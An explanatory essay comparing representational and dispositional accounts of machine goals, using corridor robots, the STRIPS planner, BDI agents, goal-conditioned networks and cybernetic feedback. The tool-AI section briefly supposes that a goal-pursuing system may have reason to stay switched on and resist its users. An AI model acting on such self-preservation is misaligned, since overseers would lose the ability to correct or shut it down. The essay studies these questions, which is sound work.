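# Explicitly represented goals and goals implicit in a system's dispositions

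## What are the two ways in which a machine can have a goal?

A goal is an outcome that a system works towards. For example, a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees, and a runner trains to finish a marathon. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what a system must be like to have a goal. On one view, something inside the system must represent the outcome and guide the system's choices. On the other, the system only has to bring the outcome about reliably, regardless of its internal workings. People usually meet both definitions or neither, so the choice between them rarely matters. But a machine can meet one without the other, and some arguments about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on whether a system "has goals" when it is unclear which definition is meant.

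### Two robots in a corridor

Two engineers might each build a robot that moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Each robot can sense which cell it is in, and at each time step it moves one cell left or right, or stays where it is. Both engineers want their robot to end up in cell 4.

Robot A has a memory entry that reads "goal = 4" and a rule for comparing its present cell with that number. It steps right if the cell is lower, steps left if it is higher, and otherwise stays. Robot B's memory has a table with one line per cell, but no goal entry. The table lists these moves: move right in cells 1, 2 and 3, stay in cell 4, and move left in cell 5.

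An outside observer could not tell the two robots apart, because they act alike in all five situations a robot can be in. If either robot is placed in cell 1, it takes three steps right and stops. If someone then moves it to cell 5, it returns to cell 4.

The difference shows when the engineers want their robots to go to cell 2 instead. Robot A's engineer replaces the 4 with a 2. Robot B's engineer has to change three of the five entries: cell 2 from right to stay, cell 3 from right to left, and cell 4 from stay to left. The entries for cells 1 and 5 don't change because they already send the robot toward cell 2. In general, moving the target from cell *g* to cell *h* takes |*g* − *h*| + 1 changes to Robot B's table and one change to Robot A. If Robot B's engineer changes only the entry for cell 4, the robot ends up moving back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever instead of stopping closer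 to cell 2.

An engineer could instead write out the right move for every cell and every possible target, which takes 25 entries:

| Target | In cell 1 | In cell 2 | In cell 3 | In cell 4 | In cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | left | left | left | left |
| 2 | right | stay | left | left | left |
| 3 | right | right | stay | left | left |
| 4 | right | right | right | stay | left |
| 5 | right | right | right | right | stay |

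Robot B contains only the row for target 4. A robot with the whole table would also need a way to select the row, most obviously a stored number from 1 to 5. That number is the same entry that Robot A has, and changing it redirects the robot just as easily. This robot looks up its moves while Robot A calculates them, but both store the target as a number. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, build similar systems that take the goal as an extra input. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of such systems, defines a goal as a compact code paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. In the corridor, the code would be the number 4, and the function could be the remaining distance.

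Tables grow quickly. A corridor of a thousand cells would need a million entries to cover every target, and Russell and Norvig (1995), in the widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, put the table for a chess-playing program at about 35<sup>100</sup> entries, a number with more than 150 digits. They illustrate the contrast with an automated taxi at a junction. A program that combines a stated destination with knowledge of the roads needs only a new destination to produce a new route. Fixed rules for when to turn work for a single destination, and to send the taxi elsewhere the engineer must replace the rules that differ for the new destination. Russell and Norvig say that all the rules must be replaced, which is a little strong, since the corridor shows that some can stay, but on a real road map a great many would still have to change.

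### Representation, disposition, policy, planner

A representation is an internal state that stands for something, as a dot on a map stands for a town. A *goal representation* is an internal state that stands for an outcome and that the system uses to select actions leading to it. If Robot B's engineer stored a 4 in memory that no rule ever reads, the 4 would stand for the outcome but would not be a goal representation, because it would not affect what Robot B did.

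A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions. The standard example, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a glass that would shatter if someone struck it. The glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Likewise, Robot B has a disposition to return from cell 5 to cell 4 even if it is never in cell 5.

A *policy* is the rule that determines which action a system takes in each situation. Both robots have the same policy, but Robot B stores the action for each situation, while Robot A computes the action when it needs it.

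A *planner* is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state to a stated goal. Robot A is not a planner, since it makes one comparison per step and never looks further ahead. Suppose someone bends the corridor into a ring, so that cell 5 opens onto cell 1. The shortest way from cell 1 to cell 4 is now two steps to the left, through cell 5. A planner with an up-to-date map would find this route, but Robots A and B would both still take three steps to the right. So a machine can represent a goal and make poor use of it, because the representation's usefulness depends on what else the machine can combine it with.

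*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes combining a goal with knowledge in this way as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Someone who wants to avoid injury, and then learns that stretching prevents it, starts to stretch; the goal stays the same, but new knowledge changes the behaviour it leads to. Psychologists test for this in animals by, for example, training a rat to find water in a maze and then moving the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot, they take that as evidence of a goal representation; if it keeps running there, they attribute this to habit. The test is better at confirming a goal representation than at ruling one out. If someone moved the robots' battery charger from cell 4 to cell 2, Robot A would fail as completely as Robot B, because although Robot A has a stored number, nothing in it updates that number.

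### The two accounts

According to the *representational account*, a system has a goal only if some internal state represents the outcome and guides what the system does. So Robot A has the goal of being in cell 4, but Robot B does not, however reliably it gets there. *Motor Representations Ground the Directedness of Actions to Goals*, a recorded lecture in the philosophy of action, applies this idea to human intentions, which represent an outcome, cause an action, and cause it in a way that would normally help the outcome occur. Robot A's entry meets all three conditions. Some psychologists would still deny that Robot A has a goal because they think only living things can have goals, but the representational account does not require that restriction.

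According to the *dispositional account*, a system has a goal if it tends to bring about the outcome across varied circumstances, whatever is inside it. Both robots therefore have the goal of being in cell 4, equally. The most similar view in philosophy is a theory of desire. In its simplest form, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Critics reply that a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but does not desire to. Many defenders therefore prefer a refined version, in which a creature that desires something is disposed to do whatever it *believes* is likely to bring it about. This version would probably exclude Robot B, which has no beliefs in any ordinary sense about where its moves lead. The dispositional account's requirement of "varied circumstances" helps rule out the stutter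 without mentioning belief, because a stutter involves no adjustment to the situation, whereas Robot B moves right or left as needed to reach the same cell.

The representational account counts some goals that the dispositional account does not. Suppose someone crosses the wires to Robot A's motor, so that the command for "right" moves it left. From any cell except cell 4, the robot now travels away from its target and ends up against an end wall. An advocate of the representational account can say that it still has the goal of reaching cell 4 and is failing, since the stored 4 still governs every step and would normally bring the robot there. On the dispositional account, the robot no longer has that goal.

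Philosophers have a similar dispute about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say Rudolfo believes that a field goal is worth three points, though nobody has any idea what is inside his head. A dispositionalist agrees that he does, because on that view believing consists in a pattern of actual and possible behaviour. A representationalist holds that Rudolfo believes it only if a representation with that content plays the right part in his thinking. Professional opinion gives little guidance on how to apply this dispute to goals. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers of mind accept most of the representational view of belief, but the most widely held theory of desire is based on dispositions to act. A goal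 seems more like a desire than a belief, yet people who say a machine has a goal stored in it are describing the goal the way they would describe a belief.

Researchers on AI safety distinguish between behavioural and mechanistic goal-directedness. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* explains the difference with two kinds of simple abstract machine. A deterministic automaton has exactly one next state for each input it reads, while a nondeterministic one may have several. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, so inputs and outputs alone cannot establish whether an automaton is nondeterministic. The deterministic equivalent is usually far larger, however, which gives an observer some evidence about the mechanism. Somebody who watched a robot head correctly for cell 4 from every part of a thousand-cell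 corridor could reasonably infer that it used a rule and a number rather than a thousand separate entries, but could not be certain. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that neither approach measures an objective property of the system.

### Why nobody writes a goal into a neural network

We can find out which kind of goal a corridor robot has by inspecting its memory. This is much harder to find out for most current AI systems, because they are neural networks. A neural network is a large calculation made up of many simple units. An input, such as an image or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the answer on to further units. The weights stay fixed from one input to the next, while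 the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, called its *activations*, change with every input. Engineers start with random weights and use a training program to adjust them, rather than choosing the weights themselves. The program scores the network's outputs, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this a vast number of times.

Engineers who train a network to go to cell 4 never type "goal = 4". They choose the data, the layout of the network and the scoring method, and the scoring happens in the training program, outside the network. Russell and Norvig pointed out in 1995 that a designer applies the measure of performance from outside, and that a program can often do well by that measure without containing any explicit knowledge of it. The finished weights might amount to a comparison with a stored target, a table of moves, or some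 mixture that no engineer would have thought of. If each version reached cell 4 equally fast, each would get the same score, so training would not favor one over another.

Reading the answer off the weights is not practical either. A language model typically has billions of them, and Rajcic and Søgaard call them unfathomable to the engineer. In a small experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and it did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, but I think this goes further than the experiment supports. Raw weights are about the least promising place to look, because many different sets of weights carry out the same calculation, and "sort these points" is a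 goal only in a very minimal sense. The result leaves open whether a network's activations contain something that represents an outcome.

### Tool AI

One proposal for making advanced AI safe is to build *tool AI*, which supplies information or results on request and has no goals of its own. The discussion site LessWrong credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who gave the example of Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but doesn't drive the car. Supporters hope to get much of the benefit of a very capable system without the danger of one that acts autonomously. A system that pursues an outcome may have reason to seek things nobody asked it to seek, such as staying switched on, because being switched off could prevent that outcome. A system without goals has no such reason to resist its users.

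But the meaning of "no aims of its own" depends on whether we use the representational or the dispositional account. If an aim has to be a representation, Robot B has none, and a developer could support the claim that a network is a mere tool by searching its insides and finding no goal representation. If a disposition is enough, Robot B has an aim, and the search would not show whether the network has one. The developer would have to show that the network does not steer towards any outcome across the range of situations it might meet. Google Maps is an awkward choice as the model of a system without aims, since it stores a destination much as Robot A stores its 4.

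Which of the two accounts does the case for tool AI depend on? If researchers could show that a network contains no representation of a goal, could the network still pursue an outcome in a dangerous way?

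## What makes a goal explicitly represented?

Robot A's goal is a single number. The planner STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver) can store a much more elaborate goal, and it is still the clearest example of a machine with a goal written inside it. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) explains how the planner works out a sequence of actions for a robot that moves between rooms and pushes boxes.

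### A planner opens a door

An engineer gives STRIPS a description of the current world, a goal, and a set of *operators*, which are the actions open to the robot. Each operator has a precondition that must hold for the robot to take the action, a delete list of facts the action makes false, and an add list of facts it makes true. To predict the result of an action, the program removes the facts on the delete list from its description of the world and adds those on the add list.

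Fikes and Nilsson wrote the facts and the goal in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their relations. The goal was one formula, which a theorem prover (a program that searches for logical proofs) tried to derive from the facts. Many later planners use a simpler scheme, in which a state is a set of facts and a goal is a set of conditions. The search ends when it reaches a state whose facts include every goal condition.

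Suppose a robot is in a hall, next to the locked door of a study, and the key is in the kitchen. The engineer wants the robot to finish in the kitchen with the study door open, so the goal has two conditions: "robot in kitchen" and "door open". The robot has three operators:

| Operator | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from *x* to *y* | robot in *x* | robot in *x* | robot in *y* |
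| Take key | robot in kitchen, key in kitchen | key in kitchen | robot has key |
| Open door | robot in hall, robot has key, door locked | door locked | door open |

A plan of five actions solves the problem:

| Action | Facts afterwards | Goal conditions that hold |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | robot in hall, key in kitchen, door locked | neither |
| 1. Go to kitchen | robot in kitchen, key in kitchen, door locked | robot in kitchen |
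| 2. Take key | robot in kitchen, robot has key, door locked | robot in kitchen |
| 3. Go to hall | robot in hall, robot has key, door locked | neither |
| 4. Open door | robot in hall, robot has key, door open | door open |
| 5. Go to kitchen | robot in kitchen, robot has key, door open | both |

The robot meets one condition after its first action but has to give it up to meet the other. A program that only took actions that increased the number of conditions met would get stuck in the kitchen.

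A planner could find this plan by trying every action in every state, but Fikes and Nilsson expected that method to produce far too many states in realistic problems. STRIPS instead looks for operators that add missing conditions. "Door open" is missing at the start and "open door" adds it, so the program makes that operator's precondition a subgoal and puts it at the front of a list, ahead of the original goal. The robot has no key, so the program adds the precondition of "take key" to the front, and then the precondition of going to the kitchen, which already holds. The program then applies each operator as its precondition comes true and removes the subgoal from the list. After "open door", only the original goal is left. The robot is then in the hall, so the goal still isn't met and the program adds the last move. The program does all of this in memory before the robot moves.

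The original goal stays at the end of the list, separate from the facts and the operators. STRIPS reads the goal when it tests a state and when it looks for a useful operator. With the facts and operators unchanged, the plan ends after the fourth action if the engineer deletes "robot in kitchen" from the goal, and after the second if the goal is just "robot has key".

The subgoals are also goal representations, although nobody typed them in. "Robot has key" stands for an outcome and guides the choice of actions until the robot has the key. STRIPS constructs this subgoal because the door requires a key.

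### Beliefs, desires and intentions

STRIPS plans as if only its own actions will change the world, but a robot in a real office has to cope with people who close doors. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs designed for such settings, and their structure comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. An agent's beliefs are its stored facts about the world, its desires are outcomes it could pursue, and its intentions are the outcomes it is committed to pursuing. The program updates its beliefs from its sensors, selects an action, carries it out and repeats the cycle.

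GOAL, a programming language for such agents, keeps beliefs and goals in separate lists of logical statements. A statement is an outstanding goal if it follows from the goal list but not from the beliefs. The agent drops a goal only when its beliefs imply that the goal has been achieved. An agent whose goal is for a door to be open will drop that goal if a faulty sensor reports that the door is open, even though the door is still shut.

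A GOAL agent chooses its actions using rules an engineer wrote. For an agent that stacks blocks, one rule might permit moving block X onto block Y if the goal list contains a tower with X on Y and the tower is already built up to Y. When the rules permit several moves, the agent picks one arbitrarily. Replacing one tower with another on the goal list redirects this agent as easily as it would redirect STRIPS. But adding "door open" to the list would have no effect, because no rule deals with doors.

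In other BDI systems, a goal such as "make tea" may be only a label that triggers a stored recipe. The program marks the goal as achieved when the recipe ends, even if no tea has been made.

### A network that takes its goal as an input

Researchers in reinforcement learning write a policy as π(a | s), the probability that the system takes action *a* in situation *s*. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also depends on a goal *g*. The robot that stores the full table of 25 moves has a simple policy of this kind. With target 4 it always moves right from cell 2, so π(right | 2, 4) = 1, but with target 1 it never does, so π(right | 2, 1) = 0. An engineer could train a neural network to do the same by starting it in a random cell with a random target on each trial and rewarding it for reaching the target.

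The goal is easy to locate at the network's input. After that, the network's units combine the numbers for *g* with the numbers for *s* in a way that depends on training. The network might learn to compare its position with the target, learn a separate set of moves for each target, or ignore *g*. If every target in training happened to be cell 5, a network that always moved right would get a perfect score, and the input labelled "goal" would have no effect. A network trained on targets 1, 3 and 5 also might not reach target 2, whereas Robot A's comparison works for any cell number.

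An engineer can also remove the goal input by fixing *g* at 4. The policy π(a | s, 4) then depends only on *s*, and writing it out cell by cell gives Robot B's table. So a goal can be explicitly represented during design but not in the finished machine, and the machine will still head for that target in the same way.

### Four marks of an explicit goal

These designs suggest four marks of an explicitly represented goal. An engineer can point to it (location). The process that selects actions reads it (reading). The system checks it against the present state (comparison). And changing it, while leaving everything else alone, sends the system towards a different outcome (replacement). The designs have these marks to different degrees:

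| System | Location | Reading | Comparison | Replacement works for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIPS | yes | yes | yes | any goal that its facts and operators cover |
| Block-stacking GOAL agent | yes | yes | yes, with its beliefs | any tower |
| BDI agent with recipes | yes | yes | no | outcomes that have a recipe |
| Goal-conditioned network | at the input | depends on training | depends on training | mostly targets like those in training |
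| Robot B | no | no | no | nothing |

An entry in a system's memory can have a location, be read by the system and be replaceable without representing a goal. Robot C, for example, has the entry "direction = right" in its memory and keeps moving that way until it meets a wall. The entry has a location, the robot reads it at every step, and changing it to "left" sends the robot to cell 1 instead of cell 5. But the entry represents a movement rather than an outcome. If a builder adds a sixth cell to the right end of the corridor, Robot C will go to cell 6, while Robot A, with "goal = 5", will still stop at cell 5 because it compares its position with the stored number.

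Comparison is not necessary, however. The robot with the full table uses its stored number only to pick out a row, yet the number stands for a cell and selects the moves that lead there. Comparison does provide evidence about what the number stands for. Suppose an engineer accidentally swaps the labels on the rows for targets 2 and 4, so that a stored 4 now takes the robot to cell 2. The 4 might be a mistaken instruction to go to cell 4 or a correct instruction, in an odd code, to go to cell 2, and nothing in the robot determines which. Robot A's stored 4 is less ambiguous because the robot compares it with the reading from its position sensor, which is 4 in cell 4.

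Explicit representations are harder to locate when the system is a network or a brain. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that an explicit representation works like a written symbol, a distinct item whose form determines what it does. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, objects that brains do not seem to store information this way, because a group of neurons carries a given content jointly and each neuron also belongs to other groups. Steiner proposes that a system explicitly represents something when a distinct structure whose function is to carry that content is active in it. Two such structures may share many of their parts but not all, or nothing would distinguish them.

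Steiner's definition suits neural networks better than Fodor's does. A pattern of activations across hundreds of units could be an explicit goal even though no single unit stands for it. The weights, however, do not explicitly represent any one thing by Steiner's definition, because the same weights contribute to almost everything a network does.

Replacement is the mark best suited to experiment, and researchers have already tried to redirect trained networks by editing their activations. Redirecting a network is evidence of a goal representation only if the edit is narrow. Retraining Robot B from scratch would also change where it goes, but that would not show that it had contained one.

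### Explicit, implicit and tacit

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett divided representation into three kinds: explicit, implicit and tacit. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) develops this division. A system represents something explicitly if it physically stores an item with that meaning and can interpret and use the item. It represents something implicitly if that thing follows logically from what it represents explicitly. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A tacit representation is know-how built into the system.

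Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator. It gives 4 for 2 + 2 without using any stored rule of arithmetic, because engineers designed its circuits to behave as the rules require. Spitzer notes that if the calculator used a lookup table instead, its entries would be explicit representations.

Goals can be implicit in what a system explicitly represents. Fikes and Nilsson gave STRIPS a general rule that an object in one place is not also in another. This rule and the goal of having a box at place *a* together imply that the box should not be at place *b*, although no formula in the program expresses that requirement.

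Robot B is harder to classify. The entries in its lookup table, such as "In cell 3, move right", are written in its memory and explicitly represent moves. But the table represents cell 4 as a destination at most tacitly. Since a table can represent some things explicitly and others tacitly, calling a whole system explicit means little unless we say which content is explicit.

Spitzer argues that tacit representations are representations in the full sense. Spitzer relies on the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. A calculator's circuits carry information about how to add, and engineers built them for that purpose. The same reasoning applies to Robot B's table, which carries information about how to reach cell 4 and exists for that purpose. If Spitzer is right, Robot B seems to represent its goal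 after all, and the representational account no longer separates it from Robot A.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the representational account requires the system to *use* the representation in choosing what to do. Spitzer accepts that a calculator does not consult its circuits to find out how to add; the circuits give it the disposition to add correctly. Similarly, a tacit representation of cell 4 would be whatever gives Robot B its disposition to go there. Robot B therefore fits the dispositional account, even if its goal is called tacitly represented. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) makes a related distinction between representing a rule and merely executing it.

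### How quickly must a system be able to use its goal?

On another approach, explicitness depends on how much work it takes to use information, rather than on where the information is. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argued that ordinary intuitions about the explicit and the implicit are inconsistent. According to Steiner, Kirsh traced these intuitions to written language, where a word has a visible position, has a definite meaning that it keeps when moved to another sentence, and is immediately clear to anyone who knows the language. Kirsh gave priority to immediacy, writing that "explicitness really concerns how quickly information can be accessed".

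Kirsh's standard for "quickly" was constant time, meaning that the number of steps does not grow with the size of the problem. Robot A can fetch its target in one step, whether the corridor has five cells or a thousand. Explicitness comes in degrees. If the robot's memory contained "the square root of 16" instead of "4", it would have to do a calculation first, and the target would be less explicit.

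The idea fits Robot B well. An engineer can find its target by searching the table for the entry "stay", but the search gets longer as the table grows. It takes up to five steps in the short corridor and up to a thousand in a corridor of a thousand cells. Robot B itself has no procedure for extracting the target.

Robert Hadley, a cognitive scientist, replied that Kirsh had not shown the ordinary distinction to be seriously confused, and that the constant-time standard was far too strict. That standard would rule out nearly every sentence of a natural language, since a reader has to work out how the words fit together before understanding the sentence. Yet most people would give sentences as their first example of explicit representation. Hadley proposed definitions that still counted such clear cases as explicit.

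STRIPS supports Hadley on this point. The program has to look for a proof to find out whether its goal holds, and in first-order logic no fixed number of steps is enough for every formula. STRIPS stops searching after a preset amount of effort. On a problem in which the robot had to turn on a light, theorem proving took 83 of the program's 113 seconds of computing time. A defender of Kirsh could answer that the formula is explicit but its bearing on the present state is not. That may be right, but it implies that a goal can be explicit even when a system needs a long time to tell whether it has been reached.

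Steiner has two further objections to defining explicitness by ease of use. The philosophers Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin took Kirsh's approach further and emphasized how readily, and in how many ways, a system can use the information. But a robot's route-finder might store a destination that no other part of the robot can use. The destination would still steer the robot, so it would be odd to deny that it was explicit. Steiner also points out that a system may not be using all the information it could use. A trained network may be able to pursue many outcomes, depending on its input, without currently pursuing any of them. Kirsh's idea that explicitness has degrees survives these objections better than the constant-time threshold does.

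### What even a planner leaves unstated

A planner's goal can be fully explicit while much of what determines its behaviour is not part of the goal. Suppose the robot in the hall has a fourth operator, "force door", which opens the locked door without a key but breaks the frame. The robot can now reach its goal in two actions instead of five, by forcing the door and walking to the kitchen, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan will break the door.

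Engineers usually deal with this by giving each action a cost and having the planner minimise the total. If forcing the door costs 10 and every other action costs 1, the destructive plan costs 11 and the plan with the key costs 5, so the robot fetches the key. It will do so whenever forcing the door costs more than 4. If forcing the door costs exactly 4, the two plans tie, and whether the robot forces it may depend on which operator the engineer happened to list first.

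Anyone watching the robot fetch the key would conclude that it prefers not to damage doors. This preference comes from the number 10, since the goal contains nothing about damage. The number is stored in a specific location, the planner reads it, and changing it changes what the robot does. But like Robot C's "direction = right", it is attached to an action and does not represent an outcome.

Another engineer might have added "frame intact" to the goal conditions instead. If somebody takes the key away, the planner with this extra condition will find no plan, while the planner with the cost of 10 will break the door. When the key is available, though, both robots will fetch it, so it may seem arbitrary to say that only one of them has the goal of keeping the frame intact. Cases like this lend some support to Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

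STRIPS itself made choices that its goals did not dictate. In one test, the goal was to bring three boxes together, without specifying where. The program planned to push the second and third boxes to the first because its search had followed up that possibility. In another test, the robot had to turn on a light whose switch was too high to reach from the floor. The plan had it walk to a box, climb onto it, climb off, push it to the switch, climb back on and turn on the light. The first climb on and off was unnecessary, so four of the six actions would have been enough. Fikes and Nilsson attributed this to a search that tended to follow one line of action as far as it would go before trying others.

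A planner also relies on unstated assumptions about the world, such as that the study door stays where it is when the robot walks to the kitchen. In their technical note *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain that Cordell Green's earlier system needed a separate statement that objects keep their positions when the robot moves, and might have to prove this again after every move. The STRIPS planner needs no such statement, because it keeps every fact unless an operator's delete list removes it. The assumption that most things stay put is part of the planner's updating procedure, which makes it tacit in Dennett's sense.

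A person who inspects a planner's goal entry will learn what condition ends the search, but may learn little about what the robot will do or damage on the way to the goal.

### Goals that get in each other's way

A system can also have explicit goals and achieve none of them. Suppose Robot A has two goal entries, 1 and 5, and reads them alternately, one per step. Starting in cell 3, it reads the 5 and moves to cell 4, then reads the 1 and moves back to cell 3, and repeats this forever. Each entry has a location. The robot reads both entries, compares both with its position, and would behave differently if an engineer replaced both with 2. On the representational account the robot has two goals, but on the dispositional account it has neither, since it never reaches either cell.

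The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that accounts of agency based on internal representations have overlooked the possibility that a system's representations may not cohere. Shea uses "outcome-directedness" for approaches that consider only behaviour, and "goal-directedness" for those that require real internal representations. A behavioural approach ensures some coherence automatically, because a system that kept undoing its own work would not show the pattern of behaviour that counts as pursuing an outcome. An approach based on representations does not ensure this, because each representation can have its own content and influence, however badly it fits with the others.

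Shea therefore treats agency as a matter of degree along more than one dimension. One is how sophisticated a system is in representing goals and working out how to achieve them. Another is how well it keeps those goals from undermining each other. For example, a person at a buffet who wants both food and the good opinion of friends has to weigh the two in a fairly stable way, or each choice may undo the gains from the last. Shea thinks the risk of incoherence grows as the machinery for choosing actions becomes more complex, and notes that a good deal of incoherence is normal in people.

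The two-goal robot would visit both ends of the corridor if it kept to one entry until it reached that cell and then switched to the other. GOAL's rule that an agent keeps a goal until it believes the goal is achieved provides part of this behavior. Goals that compete for time or resources need more than this, such as fixed weights that set how much of one goal the system will give up for another.

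Shea's requirement is a condition on being an agent. It would be too strong as a condition on having a goal, since people regularly undermine goals they have. But it does limit what researchers can conclude from finding goal representations. If they found two in a trained network, they would still need to know how the network selects between them before they could predict which outcome, if either, it would bring about.

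## How can a system pursue a goal that it nowhere represents?

Robot B reaches cell 4 from anywhere in the corridor, although nothing in its memory represents cell 4 as a destination. Since the 1940s, engineers and philosophers have tried to explain such behavior in purely causal terms, without mentioning representations, beliefs or intentions. If they succeed, the dispositional account is a theory of what goals are, not just a fallback for systems in which nobody has found a goal entry.

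### Steering by error

The best-known early attempt came out of wartime engineering. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) then proposed studying both machines and animals by examining what goes into an object and what comes out, while ignoring how it works inside. The paper described a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to something else. A torpedo that seeks out its target has a goal in this sense, but a clock does not, because it runs in an orderly way without moving towards any final condition.

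The torpedo relies on *negative feedback*, which means that its remaining error controls its behaviour in a way that reduces the error. Suppose a machine is chasing a lamp and points 8 degrees to the right of it. At each step it senses the error, *e*, and turns back by *k* times that amount, so the next error is (1 − *k*)*e*. The result depends on *k*:

| *k* | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
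|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| 2.5 | 8 | −12 | 18 | −27 |

A minus sign means that the machine points to the left of the lamp. The error shrinks as long as *k* is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the machine swings wider until it misses the lamp. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this failure to the way patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, lift a glass of water. The hand swings further from side to side as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

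A machine can steer towards a lamp without representing the lamp or the goal of reaching it. It needs only two light sensors and wiring that turns it towards whichever sensor receives more light. A thermostat is a less clear-cut case, because its dial arguably represents the target temperature. A feedback system can therefore represent its goal, but it does not have to.

Whether a goal requires feedback is harder to say. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, but they also listed purposeful behaviour that lacks it, such as a snake striking at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. These claims are consistent only if a signal that arrives before the strike counts as feedback, which makes the term much looser.

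### One end from many starting points

Several philosophers of biology, among them Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, focused on the pattern of behaviour that feedback tends to produce. Sommerhoff's example was a chicken pecking at a grain. A mechanical double that looked just like the chicken could be built to peck at one fixed spot, where somebody had placed a grain. Anyone who saw each peck once could not tell them apart. But if the grain had been an inch to the left, the chicken would have pecked an inch to the left, while the double would have pecked the same spot and missed.

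Robot D moves in the same corridor but has no sensor. It plays back a fixed recording: right, right, right, stop. Like Robot B, it reaches cell 4 when it starts in cell 1. Robot B also reaches cell 4 from the other four cells, but Robot D does not.

Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines the two properties that these philosophers relied on. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it achieves the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances, within some range, that would otherwise prevent the outcome. Robot B is plastic, and it is persistent because it will walk back to cell 4 if somebody drags it away. But it can compensate for only a narrow range of disturbances. If somebody puts a locked gate between cells 2 and 3, it will push against the gate forever.

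Nagel gave a more formal version, which describes a system by the states of its parts and uses G for some state of the whole. A *primary variation* is a change in one part that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed the same. The system is directed towards G if the other parts then change in a way that keeps it in G or returns it there. Human blood, for example, is about 90 per cent water, and when extra water would otherwise dilute it, the kidneys become more active and restore the balance. Nagel allowed that systems are more goal-directed when they can offset a wider range of variations.

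None of these definitions uses the word "goal" or a similar term, so they are not circular. An observer can also test for plasticity and persistence by moving the grain or dragging the robot, without examining the internals of any system.

In 2012 the philosopher Michael Trestman named two kinds of goal pursuit. *Implicit goal-directedness* is a causal pattern in which a system's behaviour converges on the same result from varied conditions. *Explicit goal-directedness* requires the system to represent the goal state. Trestman separated both from evolutionary function, the benefit that led natural selection to preserve a trait. For example, *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) discusses plankton that move up and down in the water every day. Experiments with artificial lights can show that the plankton are keeping the light around them constant, but the evolutionary benefit probably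 comes from something that varies with light, such as the risk from predators. A machine's implicit goal can similarly differ from its designer's purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon might reliably hunt down people its designer never meant it to kill.

Behaviour that looks planned can come from a simple rule. Okasha describes *Portia*, a spider that takes long detours around obstacles to reach its prey, even when it loses sight of the prey. Experiments suggest that it chooses its direction at each moment by whether it sees horizontal lines, although it appears to scan the ground and work out a route. This is good evidence that the spider does not represent its route, but weaker evidence that it does not represent its prey, because it could follow a simple steering rule and still represent what it is hunting.

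### The pendulum

A pendulum returns to its lowest point from any angle, and does so again after a gust of wind. Its behavior is plastic and persistent, but few people would say that it has the goal of hanging straight down. The same is true of a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl.

Nagel's answer, adapted from Sommerhoff, was an extra condition called *orthogonality*. The state of one relevant part must not determine the state of another at the same moment through a law of nature. A pendulum fails this condition because its angle from the vertical determines the force pulling it back. Nagel contrasted it with the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the steam supply to an engine. The speeds of the arms and the engine are related only because an engineer connected them. If the governor is disconnected, any speed of the arms is compatible with any speed of the engine.

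Robot B passes this test easily. No law of nature connects being in cell 3 with moving right. With three possible moves in each of five cells, the engineer could have written 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 tables, and only one of them brings the robot to cell 4 from every cell and keeps it there.

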